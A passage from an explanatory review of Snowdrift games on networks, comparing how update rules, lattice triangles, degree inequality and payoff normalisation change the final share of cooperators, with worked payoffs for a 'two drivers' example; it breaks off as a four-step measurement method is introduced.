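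Under death–birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete when both are next to the same empty place, and they usually don't play each other. Each still has one neighbour of its own kind and k − 2 average ones, but the remaining neighbour is the player who just died. If that player was a defector, the cooperator earns 1 + S from its two non-average neighbours and the defector earns 0 from its two. If that player was a cooperator, these payoffs are 2 and T. In the drivers' game, the cooperator is ahead by 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, whereas under pairwise comparison it was 0.2 behind. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the Δ for death–birth updating in the table below.

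Ohtsuki and Nowak call the rule death–birth only when a player's neighbours alone compete for the place. If the player's old strategy competes too, they call it imitation updating, the version that gave the 35% in the first part's comparison of update rules. Imitation updating mixes competition between neighbours with competition between neighbours of neighbours, and for the drivers its Δ lies between those of the other two rules.

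| Update rule | Δ | Δ for the drivers, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | (1 + S − T)/(k − 2) | −0.10 |
| Imitation | (k + 3 + 3S − 3T)/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | 0.24 |
| Death–birth | (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | 0.38 |

A fourth rule, birth–death updating, has the same Δ as pairwise comparison. Here a player reproduces with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. (The 2009 review by Roca and colleagues prints the imitation and death–birth formulas under each other's names. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* repeats the death–birth formula as Ohtsuki and Nowak gave it.)

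### The new boundary

The population settles where g(x) + Δ = 0, which gives

x* = (S + Δ)/(S + T − 1)

if this lies between 0 and 1. It exceeds 1 exactly when Δ is above T − 1, and then the population goes to full cooperation. Putting in the three formulas for Δ gives the following conditions:

| Update rule | A Snowdrift game ends in full cooperation if |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | S > (k − 1)(T − 1) |
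| Imitation | k + 3S > (k² + k − 3)(T − 1) |
| Death–birth | k + S > (k² − k − 1)(T − 1) |

Two example games are played on a network where each player has four neighbours. The first has T = 1.2 and S = 0.8. Under pairwise comparison, Δ is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is more than T − 1 = 0.2, so defectors die out. The second is the drivers' game.

| | T = 1.2, S = 0.8 | T = 1.6, S = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 80% | 40% |
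| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 30% |
| Imitation | 100% | 64% |
| Death–birth | 100% | 78% |

Pairwise comparison moves the two games in opposite directions because the network multiplies the distance between the well-mixed share of cooperators and 50% by k/(k − 2). With four neighbours the distance doubles, so 40% becomes 30%, and 80% would become 110%, which means full cooperation. A Snowdrift game therefore ends in full cooperation under pairwise comparison if its well-mixed share of cooperators is above 1 − 1/k, and in full defection if that share is below 1/k. For k = 4 these limits are 75% and 25%.

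Death–birth and imitation updating raise the share of cooperators in every Snowdrift game with T up to 2. How far they move the boundary depends mostly on the number of neighbours. In Hauert's version of the game, with S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, the population ends in full cooperation if the cost-to-benefit ratio r is below the following values:

| Neighbours (k) | Pairwise comparison | Imitation | Death–birth |
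|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The two drivers have r = 0.6, so they reach full cooperation only with three neighbours and death–birth updating. With 20 neighbours, the update rules give nearly the same results, and the game has to be almost a Harmony game to end in full cooperation.

With S = 0.4 and four neighbours, death–birth updating leads to full cooperation for T up to 1.4, compared with 1 in a well-mixed population. Above that limit the share of cooperators falls continuously, as it does without the network, and at T = 1.45 it is 94%.

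A Harmony game remains a Harmony game on a regular network. With S above 0 and T below 1, the numerator of Δ is positive under all three rules, because the smallest of the three numerators, 1 + S − T, is positive. Both ends of the line were already above zero, and the network raises them further.

Because the shift leaves the slope unchanged, the line for a Snowdrift game still falls from left to right. The network can therefore turn the game into a Harmony game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, but never into a Stag Hunt, whose line rises. According to this theory, a Snowdrift game on a regular network always has a single stable outcome, whatever the initial share of cooperators. The shift can also create a mixture where there was none. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 0 for a cooperator facing a defector, 8 for the defector and 1 for mutual defection.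 In a well-mixed population everyone ends up defecting, but with three neighbours each and death–birth updating, half the population cooperates.

### Triangles, communities and other games

Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite network without loops. A large random network comes close to this, because short loops become rare as it grows. Lattices are further from it, since even the square lattice with four neighbours has many loops of four, and the one with eight also has triangles. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) gives an example from a group game, where the exact condition for cooperation to succeed depends on the network's clustering but the condition from pair approximation does not.

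The exact results come from coalescent theory, which traces players' strategies back to the common ancestor they were copied from. It works for any network under weak selection, but its equations involve every pair of players, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000. It is usually used to test whether a lone cooperator takes over the population with a probability above 1/N, its chance if payoffs had no influence. This criterion is too coarse for Snowdrift games because both full cooperation and a lasting mixture can meet it. A formula in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) for birth–death updating in a finite population implies that a large Snowdrift population meets the criterion whenever x* is above one third, which includes a lasting mixture with 40% cooperators.

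Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, used a different method to prove that under death–birth updating the shares of strategies follow a replicator equation on many large networks, including some with loops and unequal degrees. The form of Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation therefore applies more widely than their derivation does, but their value of Δ doesn't, because the constants in Chen's equation depend on more than k. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a 2010 review, reports simulations suggesting that the average degree can sometimes stand in for k.

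Real networks also have communities, groups with many links inside and few between them. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) extends the replicator equation to networks made up of communities in which everyone has the same degree. *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (2014) reports that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, communities help cooperation take over when selection is strong and hinder it when selection is weak. That study used a collaboration network of only 379 members and did not cover Snowdrift games, so it is more a reason for caution about extrapolating than a prediction for those games.

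Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derived replicator equations for games with any number of strategies in which each player plays with all its neighbours at once. They assume weak selection and no triangles. As in the two-player case, a strategy spreads under pairwise comparison if its players earn more than their neighbours, and under death–birth updating if they earn more than their neighbours' neighbours. When payoffs differ from player to player, *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* shows that only the average payoffs matter under weak selection. If some drivers find shovelling harder than others, the population should still end at the share of cooperators that the average cost predicts.

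### Is full cooperation stable against a few defectors?

Dubey and Chakraborty also ask how many neighbours players can have before a uniform population becomes open to invasion. They call a strategy stable if its players earn more on average than the invaders and a lone invader takes over with a probability below 1/N. In a Snowdrift game, neither pure strategy is stable in an infinite well-mixed population, but they find that a pure strategy can be stable on a network if players have few enough neighbours.

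For T = 1.2 and S = 0.8, full cooperation is stable under their formulas with up to seven neighbours, unless the population is very small. Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for the same update rule predicts full cooperation with at most five neighbours, 95% cooperators with six, and 92% with seven.

The gap comes from the first condition, which compares averages over all players. When each player has six neighbours and there are only a few defectors, the average cooperator earns 6 and the average defector earns 5.76, since some of its neighbours are also defectors. But the number of cooperators changes only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours. There the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 6, so defectors spread until they make up about 5% of the population. Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition is therefore the better guide to whether any defectors persist, while Dubey and Chakraborty's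 is more informative about whether defectors could replace cooperators altogether.

### How weak is weak selection?

The equation requires a small β, but in a finite population β can also be too small. Chen's proof typically requires β to be far below 1 and far above 1/N. If β is much smaller than 1/N, chance outweighs payoffs and the population drifts to full cooperation or full defection.

Dubey and Chakraborty's equations include the size of the chance fluctuations, so we can estimate where this happens. Near x*, the share of cooperators fluctuates with a standard deviation of about

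1/√[Nβ(k − 2)(S + T − 1)]

*Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (2026) uses a more detailed method than Ohtsuki and Nowak's and obtains a consistent weak-selection result. One of its examples simulates a Prisoner's Dilemma among 100,000 players with four neighbours each and β = 1/300. If the same population played the drivers' game under pairwise comparison, the share of cooperators would stay around 30%, give or take 4 percentage points. With 1,000 players, the formula gives a variation of 39 points, more than the distance from 30% to zero, so chance would soon leave only cooperators or only defectors.

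A larger β suppresses these fluctuations, but then payoffs change x while the local shares are still settling, and the derivation of Δ no longer holds. Roca and colleagues point out that under weak selection Δ depends on S and T only through S − T, so a Snowdrift game and a Stag Hunt with the same S − T get the same shift, whereas simulations under strong selection generally show different effects on the two games. Under strong selection, a network can also lower cooperation in Snowdrift where the weak-selection equation predicts a rise.

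## Why do lattices often lower cooperation in Snowdrift games?

When players copy neighbours who earn more and payoffs strongly influence that copying, a lattice usually has fewer cooperators in a Snowdrift game than a well-mixed population does. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported this in 2004. The result surprised other researchers because Martin Nowak and Robert May had found in 1992 that cooperators can survive on a lattice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas everyone in a well-mixed population ends up defecting. Snowdrift is a milder dilemma, so a lattice seemed likely to help cooperators there too.

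Hauert and Doebeli used S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, so S = 2 − T, and the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 1 − r. EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of tutorials, describes their update rule. All of a player's neighbours compete to replace it, and each one that earned more succeeds with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. If none succeeds, the player keeps its strategy. Roca and colleagues found that this rule gives nearly the same results as the replicator rule, under which a player compares itself with only one random neighbour.

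According to Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, the lattice raises cooperation only when r is very small. At moderate r it lowers cooperation, and at large r cooperators die out. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, put numbers on this for a square lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule:

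| T | Cooperators on the lattice | Cooperators in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | almost 100% | 100% to 90% |
| 1.1 to 1.78 | fewer than when well mixed, often by more than 10 points | 90% to 22% |
| above 1.78 | none | below 22% |

For T between 1.1 and 1.5, Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection equation for pairwise comparison predicts a rise in cooperation rather than a fall. Unlike the theory, the simulations use strong selection and a lattice that contains triangles.

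### Threads instead of clumps

Doebeli and Hauert attribute the drop in cooperation to the shape of the clusters that cooperators form. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survive in large, compact clusters, where they mostly meet each other. In Snowdrift, a player does best by differing from its neighbours, so cooperators spread in thin branches instead. These branches have long borders, where defectors exploit cooperators.

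EvoLudo's demonstration starts with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators. At first defectors cannot get in, and cooperators expand. Then the border becomes uneven, and defectors reduce the stripe to a skeleton. The game of the two drivers (T = 1.6, S = 0.4) shows why defectors cannot get past a straight border. With eight neighbours, a cooperator on that border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.2. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so it cannot convert cooperators.

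Under the replicator rule, each defector on the border has a 4% chance per step of becoming a cooperator, so some switch before others. When one switches, it sticks out among the defectors, with only three cooperating neighbours, and earns 5.0. The defector beside it now has four cooperating neighbours instead of three and earns 6.4. That is more than the new cooperator earns, and more than the 6.2 earned by cooperators further along the border, whom defectors could not convert before.

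Branches of cooperators that break off from a cluster can survive in Snowdrift. In the drivers' game, a lone cooperator earns 3.2 from its eight defecting neighbours, while each of them earns only 1.6. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, S (the payoff for cooperating with a defector) is negative, so a lone cooperator always earns less than the defectors around it. Fu and colleagues found that near the point where cooperators die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cluster needs about 60 members to survive.

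They also measured cluster shape by subtracting the share of defectors among a cooperator's neighbours from the share of cooperators. The measure is 1 for a cluster with no border and −1 for a lone cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it never fell below 0.5, so at least three in four of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperated. In Snowdrift it fell from nearly 1 at small r to zero at r = 0.32, and was negative at higher r. At r = 0.32, half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperated, compared with 68% of its partners in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs.

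Fu and colleagues suggest using these shapes to tell which game microbes are playing, since biologists can rarely measure the payoffs. Yeast is one candidate, because some cells secrete an enzyme that releases food and others eat the food without making the enzyme. Compact patches of producers would suggest a Prisoner's Dilemma, and threads would suggest Snowdrift.

Roca and colleagues dispute that the shape of clusters explains why lattices help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hurt it in Snowdrift. Nowak and May's compact clusters appeared at about S = 0, the border between the two games. If payoffs alone made clusters compact on one side and thin on the other, the population's behaviour would have to change abruptly at that border, but neither the payoffs nor the equilibria jump there. Nowak and May also used unconditional imitation, in which everyone copies their best-earning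 neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli used a probabilistic rule. Measurements by Fu and colleagues confirm that the threadlike clusters exist, but they depend on the update rule as well as the game.

### Rules that give the opposite result

Killingback and Doebeli had already studied the Hawk–Dove game on a lattice in 1996 and found fewer hawks, and so more cooperation, than in a well-mixed population. They too used unconditional imitation.

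In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues replaced copying with best response. They started with 10,000 players on a square lattice, half of them cooperators. Players who would have earned more with the other strategy switched to it with a fixed probability. The size of that probability affected only how quickly the population settled.

On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, about 70% of players cooperated at T = 1.2, compared with 80% in a well-mixed population. At T = 1.8, the figures were about 30% and 20%. The lattice lowered cooperation at small T and raised it at large T, the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli had found. Cooperators survived at every T between 1 and 2.

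The reversal occurs because each player has only a few neighbours. A best-responding player cooperates if the share of cooperators among its neighbours is below x_e, the well-mixed equilibrium, and defects if it is above. When T is just above 1, x_e is just below 100%, so a player whose eight neighbours all cooperate gains by defecting. A settled population therefore cannot contain a three-by-three block of cooperators, and at least one player in nine must defect, although a well-mixed population would have almost no defectors. By the same reasoning, when T is just below 2, a player whose neighbours all defect gains by cooperating, so at least one player in nine must cooperate.

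By looking for small blocks of players that can tile the lattice, Sysi-Aho and colleagues found the lowest and highest possible share of cooperators for each range of T. Their simulated averages all fall between these limits. Some of the ranges are:

| T | Well mixed | Limits on the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.125 | 100% to 88% | 75% to 89% |
| 1.375 to 1.5 | 63% to 50% | 50% to 67% |
| 1.625 to 1.75 | 38% to 25% | 33% to 50% |
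| 1.875 to 2 | 13% to 0% | 11% to 25% |

The limits change only at multiples of one eighth, because the share of cooperators among a player's eight neighbours is always a multiple of one eighth. The simulated curve has steps at the same places. Under best response on a lattice, cooperation also drops abruptly at the border between Harmony and Snowdrift. Everyone cooperates when T is below 1, but at most 89% do as soon as T is above 1. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators falls continuously.

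Doebeli and Hauert call their result robust to changes in the update rule, and EvoLudo and Fu and colleagues report similar checks. These checks include simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating, several lattices, and the Fermi rule. In all of them, players copy a better-earning neighbour with some probability, so the checks don't cover best response or unconditional imitation.

### One design for every game

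Roca and colleagues simulated all four classes of game under several update rules to find out which differences between the studies mattered. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, for a total of 1,681 games. They ran each game 100 times, with 10,000 players, half of them cooperating at the start, and 10,000 steps per run. They averaged the last 1,000 steps of each run that did not end in full cooperation or full defection. They criticised Hauert's 2002 survey of the same games for stopping after 48 steps on a lattice of 51 by 51 players, when such populations need well over 1,000 steps to settle.

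They compared each lattice with a well-mixed population and with a random network of the same degree but almost no triangles.

Under the replicator rule, networks had a negligible effect on Harmony games, which still ended in full cooperation, and on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which still ended in full defection. Networks lowered average cooperation in Snowdrift and raised it in Stag Hunt. The square lattice with four neighbours gave almost the same results as a random network with four. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice had a much larger effect than the random network.

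Clustering accounts for this pattern. It is zero on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 on the triangular lattice with six, and 0.43 on the square lattice with eight. Roca and colleagues also turned lattices into small-world networks by rewiring 1% of the links without changing anyone's number of neighbours. Most triangles remained, and the outcomes hardly changed. The number of triangles also explains an older disagreement. One group, using four neighbours, had found that lattices and random networks support cooperation equally well, while two others, using eight, had found that clustering matters.

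The update rule mattered even more for Snowdrift:

| Update rule | Effect of a lattice with six or eight neighbours on Snowdrift |
|---|---|
| Replicator rule | lowers cooperation |
| All better-earning neighbours compete | lowers cooperation by about as much |
| Death–birth, with the player's old strategy competing | very small |
| Unconditional imitation | raises cooperation strongly |

Killingback and Doebeli's finding that lattices raise cooperation and Hauert and Doebeli's finding that lattices lower it therefore both hold, each for the update rule it used. Whether players update together or one at a time makes little difference under the replicator rule. Under unconditional imitation, it matters mainly in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above about 1.67.

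### How triangles lower cooperation

On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, players who are side by side share four neighbours, and players who touch at a corner share two. A player who joins a group of cooperators by copying one of them is therefore already linked to some of that cooperator's neighbours, many of whom also cooperate. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, adjacent players share none, so a player who copies a cooperator can count only on that cooperator.

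Roca and colleagues explain the effects on both games by comparing the share of cooperators around a player, which sets the player's payoff, with the share in the whole population. In a Stag Hunt, cooperators earn more than defectors where the local share is above the tipping point x_e. When S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, x_e is 65%, so a well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators ends in full defection. On the lattice, some groups exceed 65% by chance, and their members convert the defectors around them. Triangles in the lattice keep the local share high as a group grows. In a simulation with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, cooperators took over the whole population.

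In Snowdrift, x_e is a stable point and, unlike in Stag Hunt, cooperators earn less than defectors where the local share of cooperators is above x_e. A group of cooperators raises the payoffs of the defectors around it more than its own, so its members turn to defection. The population settles when the local share is about x_e. If the share in the whole population is lower than the local share, it must therefore be below x_e. Because groups break up soon after they form, cooperation falls less in Snowdrift than it rises in Stag Hunt. In a Harmony game, cooperators earn more at any local share, so grouping does not affect the outcome.

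The local share cannot be higher than the population share for everybody. When all players have k neighbours, each cooperator appears in exactly k neighbourhoods, so the average local share equals the share in the population. The local share matters only where cooperators and defectors meet, because only there can copying change anything. For example, the drivers' game with four neighbours settled at 30% cooperators under weak selection and pairwise comparison. By the same formulas, a neighbouring cooperator and defector then each have on average 1.6 cooperators among their four neighbours, or 40%, which is x_e.

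Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, the network pushes the share of cooperators away from 50% symmetrically in either direction. Roca and colleagues found this symmetry under the Fermi rule at β = 0.1 on the lattice with eight neighbours, and the effects were small. Copying is almost random under weak selection, so a change in one neighbourhood spreads out before it affects the players there, and strong groups don't form. At β = 10, the results resembled those of the replicator rule, with a larger effect in Stag Hunt than in Snowdrift.

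### Why straight borders favour cooperators

Unconditional imitation is deterministic. In the drivers' game, every defector on a straight border copies a neighboring cooperator with a payoff of 6.2, because no defector earns more than 4.8. The whole row switches to cooperation at the same step, so the border stays straight, without the uneven places that let defectors in under the replicator rule.

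For any S and T on a lattice with eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 + 3S and a defector 3T. The border advances into the defectors' territory if

T − S < 5/3

With six neighbours, the limit on T − S is 2. In the part of the Snowdrift quadrant with S below 1 and T below 2, the border advances in every game with six neighbours and in about 94% of games with eight. Along Hauert and Doebeli's line, S = 2 − T, the border with eight neighbours advances when T is below 1.83. Roca and colleagues identify these limits as the most important lines between full cooperation and full defection under this rule.

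The starting share of cooperators then hardly matters. When each player has eight neighbours, a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to start the expansion, and a random starting population of 10,000 almost always contains one. Under the replicator rule, the outcome of a Stag Hunt on the same lattice does depend on the starting share.

A few defectors can survive behind the advancing border. For example, when T = 1.2, S = 0.8 and everyone updates at once, a lone defector among cooperators earns 8T = 9.6, more than any cooperator can earn, so its eight neighbours copy it. In the resulting block of nine defectors, those at the corners earn 5T = 6 and the others less, while the cooperators around them earn up to 7.8, so the outer eight return to cooperation. The middle one has only defectors to copy, so it keeps defecting. The number of defectors alternates between one and nine forever,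 while the rest of the population cooperates.

Because of small patterns like this, outcomes under unconditional imitation can change suddenly when one group's payoff overtakes another's, and cooperation doesn't always fall steadily as T rises.

### Where each strategy dies out

Small patterns also help locate the edges of the mixed region when copying depends on chance. In *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game* (2006), Zhong, Zheng and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on a ring, each linked to its k nearest players, half on each side. Each player decided whether to copy a random neighbour by comparing their average payoffs per neighbour. They found that defectors die out below a lower threshold in r and cooperators die out above an upper one.

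The lower threshold depends on the last group of defectors that can disappear. A lone defector cannot disappear, because it earns 1 + r from every neighbour, more than any cooperator earns. It can only spread, which creates two adjacent defectors. Each has k − 1 cooperating neighbours and earns (k − 1)(1 + r) in total, while a cooperator linked to only one of them earns k − r. Cooperators can replace the pair if k − r is larger, which is true when r < 1/k.

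For general payoffs, the same comparison gives S > (k − 1)(T − 1). This matches the weak-selection condition for full cooperation under pairwise comparison, even though selection here is strong and the ring has many triangles.

Defectors often survive at values of r a little below 1/k. When r is between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, cooperators linked to both members of a pair of neighbouring defectors earn less than those defectors do, and are likely to become defectors themselves before cooperators replace the pair. With six or more neighbours, Zhong and colleagues saw defectors die out within 10,000 steps only for r below about 1/(k + 1). Extending the runs to 300,000 steps moved the measured threshold only slowly towards 1/k.

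The upper threshold is the highest r at which a lone cooperator can hold out. A lone cooperator with k neighbours earns k(1 − r), and each defector around it earns 1 + r, so it can hold out as long as r is no more than 1 − 2/(k + 1). For eight neighbours this is 7/9, or 0.78, the value that Fu and colleagues derived for the lattice and confirmed by simulation. The formula also fits the ring, where Zhong and colleagues found that the upper threshold plus twice the lower threshold is about 1 for k of six or more.

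| Neighbours (k) | Defectors die out below r = | Cooperators die out above r = | Cooperators die out above r =, weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The calculated lower threshold is the same under strong and weak selection, but cooperators die out at a smaller r when selection is strong. The range of r with a mixed population therefore shrinks at its upper end, where cooperators are rare.

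Zhong and colleagues then rewired the ring's links at random, which gives players different numbers of neighbours. The mixed region widened because the lower threshold fell and the upper one rose. For an average of six neighbours, their fitted formula gives a lower threshold of about 0.15 without rewiring and 0.10 with every link rewired. The rewired networks also had more cooperators than the original ring over a wide range of r.

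They conclude that the spread in the number of neighbours sets the thresholds and that clustering does not. On the original ring, clustering rises and the lower threshold falls as k increases. If clustering caused that fall, they argue, rewiring should raise the threshold because it destroys triangles, but rewiring lowers it. However, having more neighbours lowers the threshold by itself, as the value 1/k shows, so comparing rings with different k does not isolate the effect of clustering. Roca and colleagues' explanation would also predict the rise in cooperation after rewiring, since the rewired network has fewer triangles.

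All these thresholds lie on the single line S = 2 − T. *Analyzing phase diagrams and phase transitions in networked competing populations* (2011) extends the method of last surviving patterns to cases where S and T vary independently. It gives formulas for the borders between uniform and mixed populations and places the transition between them in the directed percolation class, a standard type in physics for processes that can die out. On the ring, changing only S or only T can take the population from uniform to mixed and back to uniform, so a single threshold is not enough to locate the mixed region.

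## Do unequal or changing connections push a Snowdrift population to full cooperation?

Players on a lattice or ring all have the same number of neighbours, but in many real networks a few hubs have far more links than everyone else. If players compare their total payoffs, hubs can spread cooperation until no defectors are left, even in Snowdrift games where a well-mixed population would have few cooperators. The effect disappears or reverses if players compare payoffs per neighbour. Letting players change partners can also bring a Snowdrift population close to full cooperation, although a large but finite population does not stay there.

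### Cooperating and defecting hubs

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, start from the fact that a player's total payoff depends on its degree. A cooperator with k neighbours, d of them defectors, earns (k − d) + dS, while a defector in the same position earns (k − d)T. When degrees differ, a player can therefore earn more than its neighbours just by having more links.

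Take the game of the two drivers (T = 1.6, S = 0.4) on a network where ordinary players have four neighbours and a hub has 50. An ordinary cooperator earns at most 4 and an ordinary defector at most 6.4. A hub earns the following amounts:

| Cooperators among the hub's 50 neighbours | A cooperating hub earns | A defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
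| 0 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose that half of each hub's neighbours cooperate at first. The defecting hub earns slightly more than the cooperating one, but both earn over five times as much as any ordinary neighbour, so their neighbours tend to copy them. Cooperation then spreads around the cooperating hub, raising its payoff towards 50, while the defecting hub loses the cooperators it was exploiting.

A defecting hub with only two cooperating neighbours left earns 3.2. If one of them has three other neighbours who all cooperate, that player earns 3.4, so the hub may copy it. Once the hub cooperates, it earns at least 20, even if all its neighbours defect, and they start to copy it. A defecting hub linked to a cooperating hub can switch much earlier, as soon as its payoff falls below the other hub's.

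Ordinary defectors can still convert ordinary cooperators. But under the replicator rule, players never copy someone who earns less than they do, so an ordinary defector cannot convert a cooperating hub, and the hub keeps turning its neighbours back into cooperators. Roca and colleagues call this a bias in how players switch strategies. In a settled Snowdrift mixture on an equal-degree network, each player keeps alternating between the two strategies, but on an unequal network the best-connected players tend to remain cooperators and the rest follow them.

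The process depends on S being above 0. A cooperating hub with 50 defecting neighbours earns 50S, which is 20 for the drivers and far more than an ordinary defector can earn. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.2, the same hub would earn −10, and more than a sixth of its neighbours would have to cooperate for it to earn more than 0. This is why Roca and colleagues find that unequal degrees help mainly in the Snowdrift quadrant. Santos and colleagues also conclude that a negative S is a stronger obstacle to cooperation than a T above 1.

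### How much inequality does it take?

Santos and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on networks with increasingly unequal degrees. On random networks with a bell-shaped distribution of degrees, cooperators lost out in Snowdrift only at higher T than in a well-mixed population. On scale-free networks with random links, cooperators dominated at every T tested, up to 2.

Defectors died out in the whole Snowdrift quadrant on networks grown by the Barabási–Albert method, which adds players one at a time, with each newcomer tending to link to players who already have many links. The oldest players become the largest hubs and are linked to one another. When Santos and colleagues reshuffled the links but kept each player's number of links the same, cooperation fell, so links between hubs matter too. The results were the same for populations between 100 and 100,000. They apply to players who respond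 only to payoffs, and can change when players also respond to each other's opinions.

Roca and colleagues compared three networks with an average of eight neighbours. In the first, every player had exactly eight. The second was an Erdős–Rényi network, which places links between random pairs of players, so that degrees vary moderately around the average. The third was a Barabási–Albert network. They ran all three under two update rules:

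| Game | Effect of more unequal degrees, replicator rule | Effect of more unequal degrees, unconditional imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | clearly more cooperation | more cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | weak | less cooperation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | weak | most cooperation on the Erdős–Rényi network |

In Snowdrift, the gain in cooperation also held at other average degrees and under other update rules. This is unusual, since a lattice can raise or lower cooperation in Snowdrift depending on the update rule.

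Hubs may not be the only reason cooperators do well on scale-free networks. Real scale-free networks also contain many triangles. According to *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018), cooperators on such networks form clusters that shield them from defectors.

### Simulations in which hubs do not help

Iyer and Killingback reached a different conclusion. They simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 generations under the Fermi rule with β = 1, starting with half of them cooperating. Their cooperation index is the final share of cooperators averaged over all values of ρ, the cost of shovelling divided by the benefit of getting home, from 0 to 1. In a well-mixed population, the index is 2 − ln 4, or about 0.614.

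The index was highest when everyone had the same degree, slightly lower on networks with moderately unequal degrees, and lower still on scale-free networks. Raising the clustering of scale-free networks from 0 to 0.5 had no appreciable effect. Assortativity, the tendency of well-connected players to link to each other, ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, and the index rose slightly at both ends of that range.

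The average number of neighbours mattered more. In the drivers' game (ρ = 0.75), cooperation fell steadily towards the 40% found in a well-mixed population as the average degree rose to 20. Four real networks fitted the same pattern. The index was much higher than 0.614 on a network of high-energy physics co-authors and a map of the Internet, which both average just over five links per node. It was only slightly higher than 0.614 on networks of astrophysics co-authors and New Orleans Facebook users, which average 23 and 48 links per node.

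Iyer and Killingback suggest that hubs hinder cooperation because a hub's many neighbours resemble the population average, so a cooperating hub is not surrounded by other cooperators. But hubs in their model also earn no more than other players, because when one player considers copying another, each plays a single game with one random neighbour and the rule compares only those two payoffs. This rules out the mechanism of Santos and colleagues, which depends on hubs earning more.

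Their results also differ from the weak-selection theory for pairwise comparison, which predicts 30% cooperators for the drivers when everyone has four neighbours. Iyer and Killingback found more than 40%. A possible reason is that the two players in a comparison never play each other in their model, so the defector earns nothing from the cooperator it competes with. This would raise cooperation in Snowdrift. It would also fit their Prisoner's Dilemma result, in which cooperation prevailed if the benefit was more than k − 1 times the cost, because pair approximation gives that condition when the two players don't play each other. This explanation is tentative, since their description of the model doesn't mention such a rule.

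### Total payoffs and payoffs per neighbour

When players compare total payoffs, a constant added to every payoff counts once per link, so it can change the outcome on a network where some players have more links than others. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) looks for a way to fix this.

Suppose that each meeting costs both drivers 1 in time, whatever they do. The payoffs become 0 for sharing the work, −0.6 for shovelling alone, 0.6 for letting the other shovel, and −1 if neither does. The best replies are the same as before. For a cooperator with half its neighbours cooperating, the earnings are:

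| | Hub, 50 neighbours | Ordinary player, 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff, original game | 35 | 2.8 |
| Total payoff, each meeting costs 1 | −15 | −1.2 |
| Payoff per neighbour, original game | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the cost per meeting, the hub earns less than its neighbours, so it copies them instead of them copying it. Comparing payoffs per neighbour avoids this problem, because a constant then adds the same amount to everyone's score, but it also removes the hub's advantage. The 2009 paper proposes a compromise that subtracts, for every link, the amount a player could guarantee itself by playing safe. In the drivers' game this is the 0.4 from shovelling. A cooperating hub surrounded by defectors then earns 0 instead of 20, so it loses the advantage that a positive S gave it. It still earns more than an ordinary cooperator once some of its neighbours cooperate.

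Whether hubs help therefore depends on how much a link is worth in itself. Using total payoffs makes sense if players accumulate what they gain, such as food or money, and links take few resources to maintain.

Zhong and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, and in their simulations unequal degrees made full cooperation harder to reach. Defectors died out only when r was below a threshold, and the inverse of that threshold rose in proportion to the standard deviation of the players' degrees. This is probably because defectors last longest where players have many neighbours, and an unequal network has more such places.

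### Measuring the game that the whole population plays

The final share of cooperators doesn't reveal how the population got there. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, therefore measured the direction of change at every level of cooperation. In a well-mixed population, the equations give this direction. On a network it depends on who is next to whom, so they computed it from simulations in four steps:

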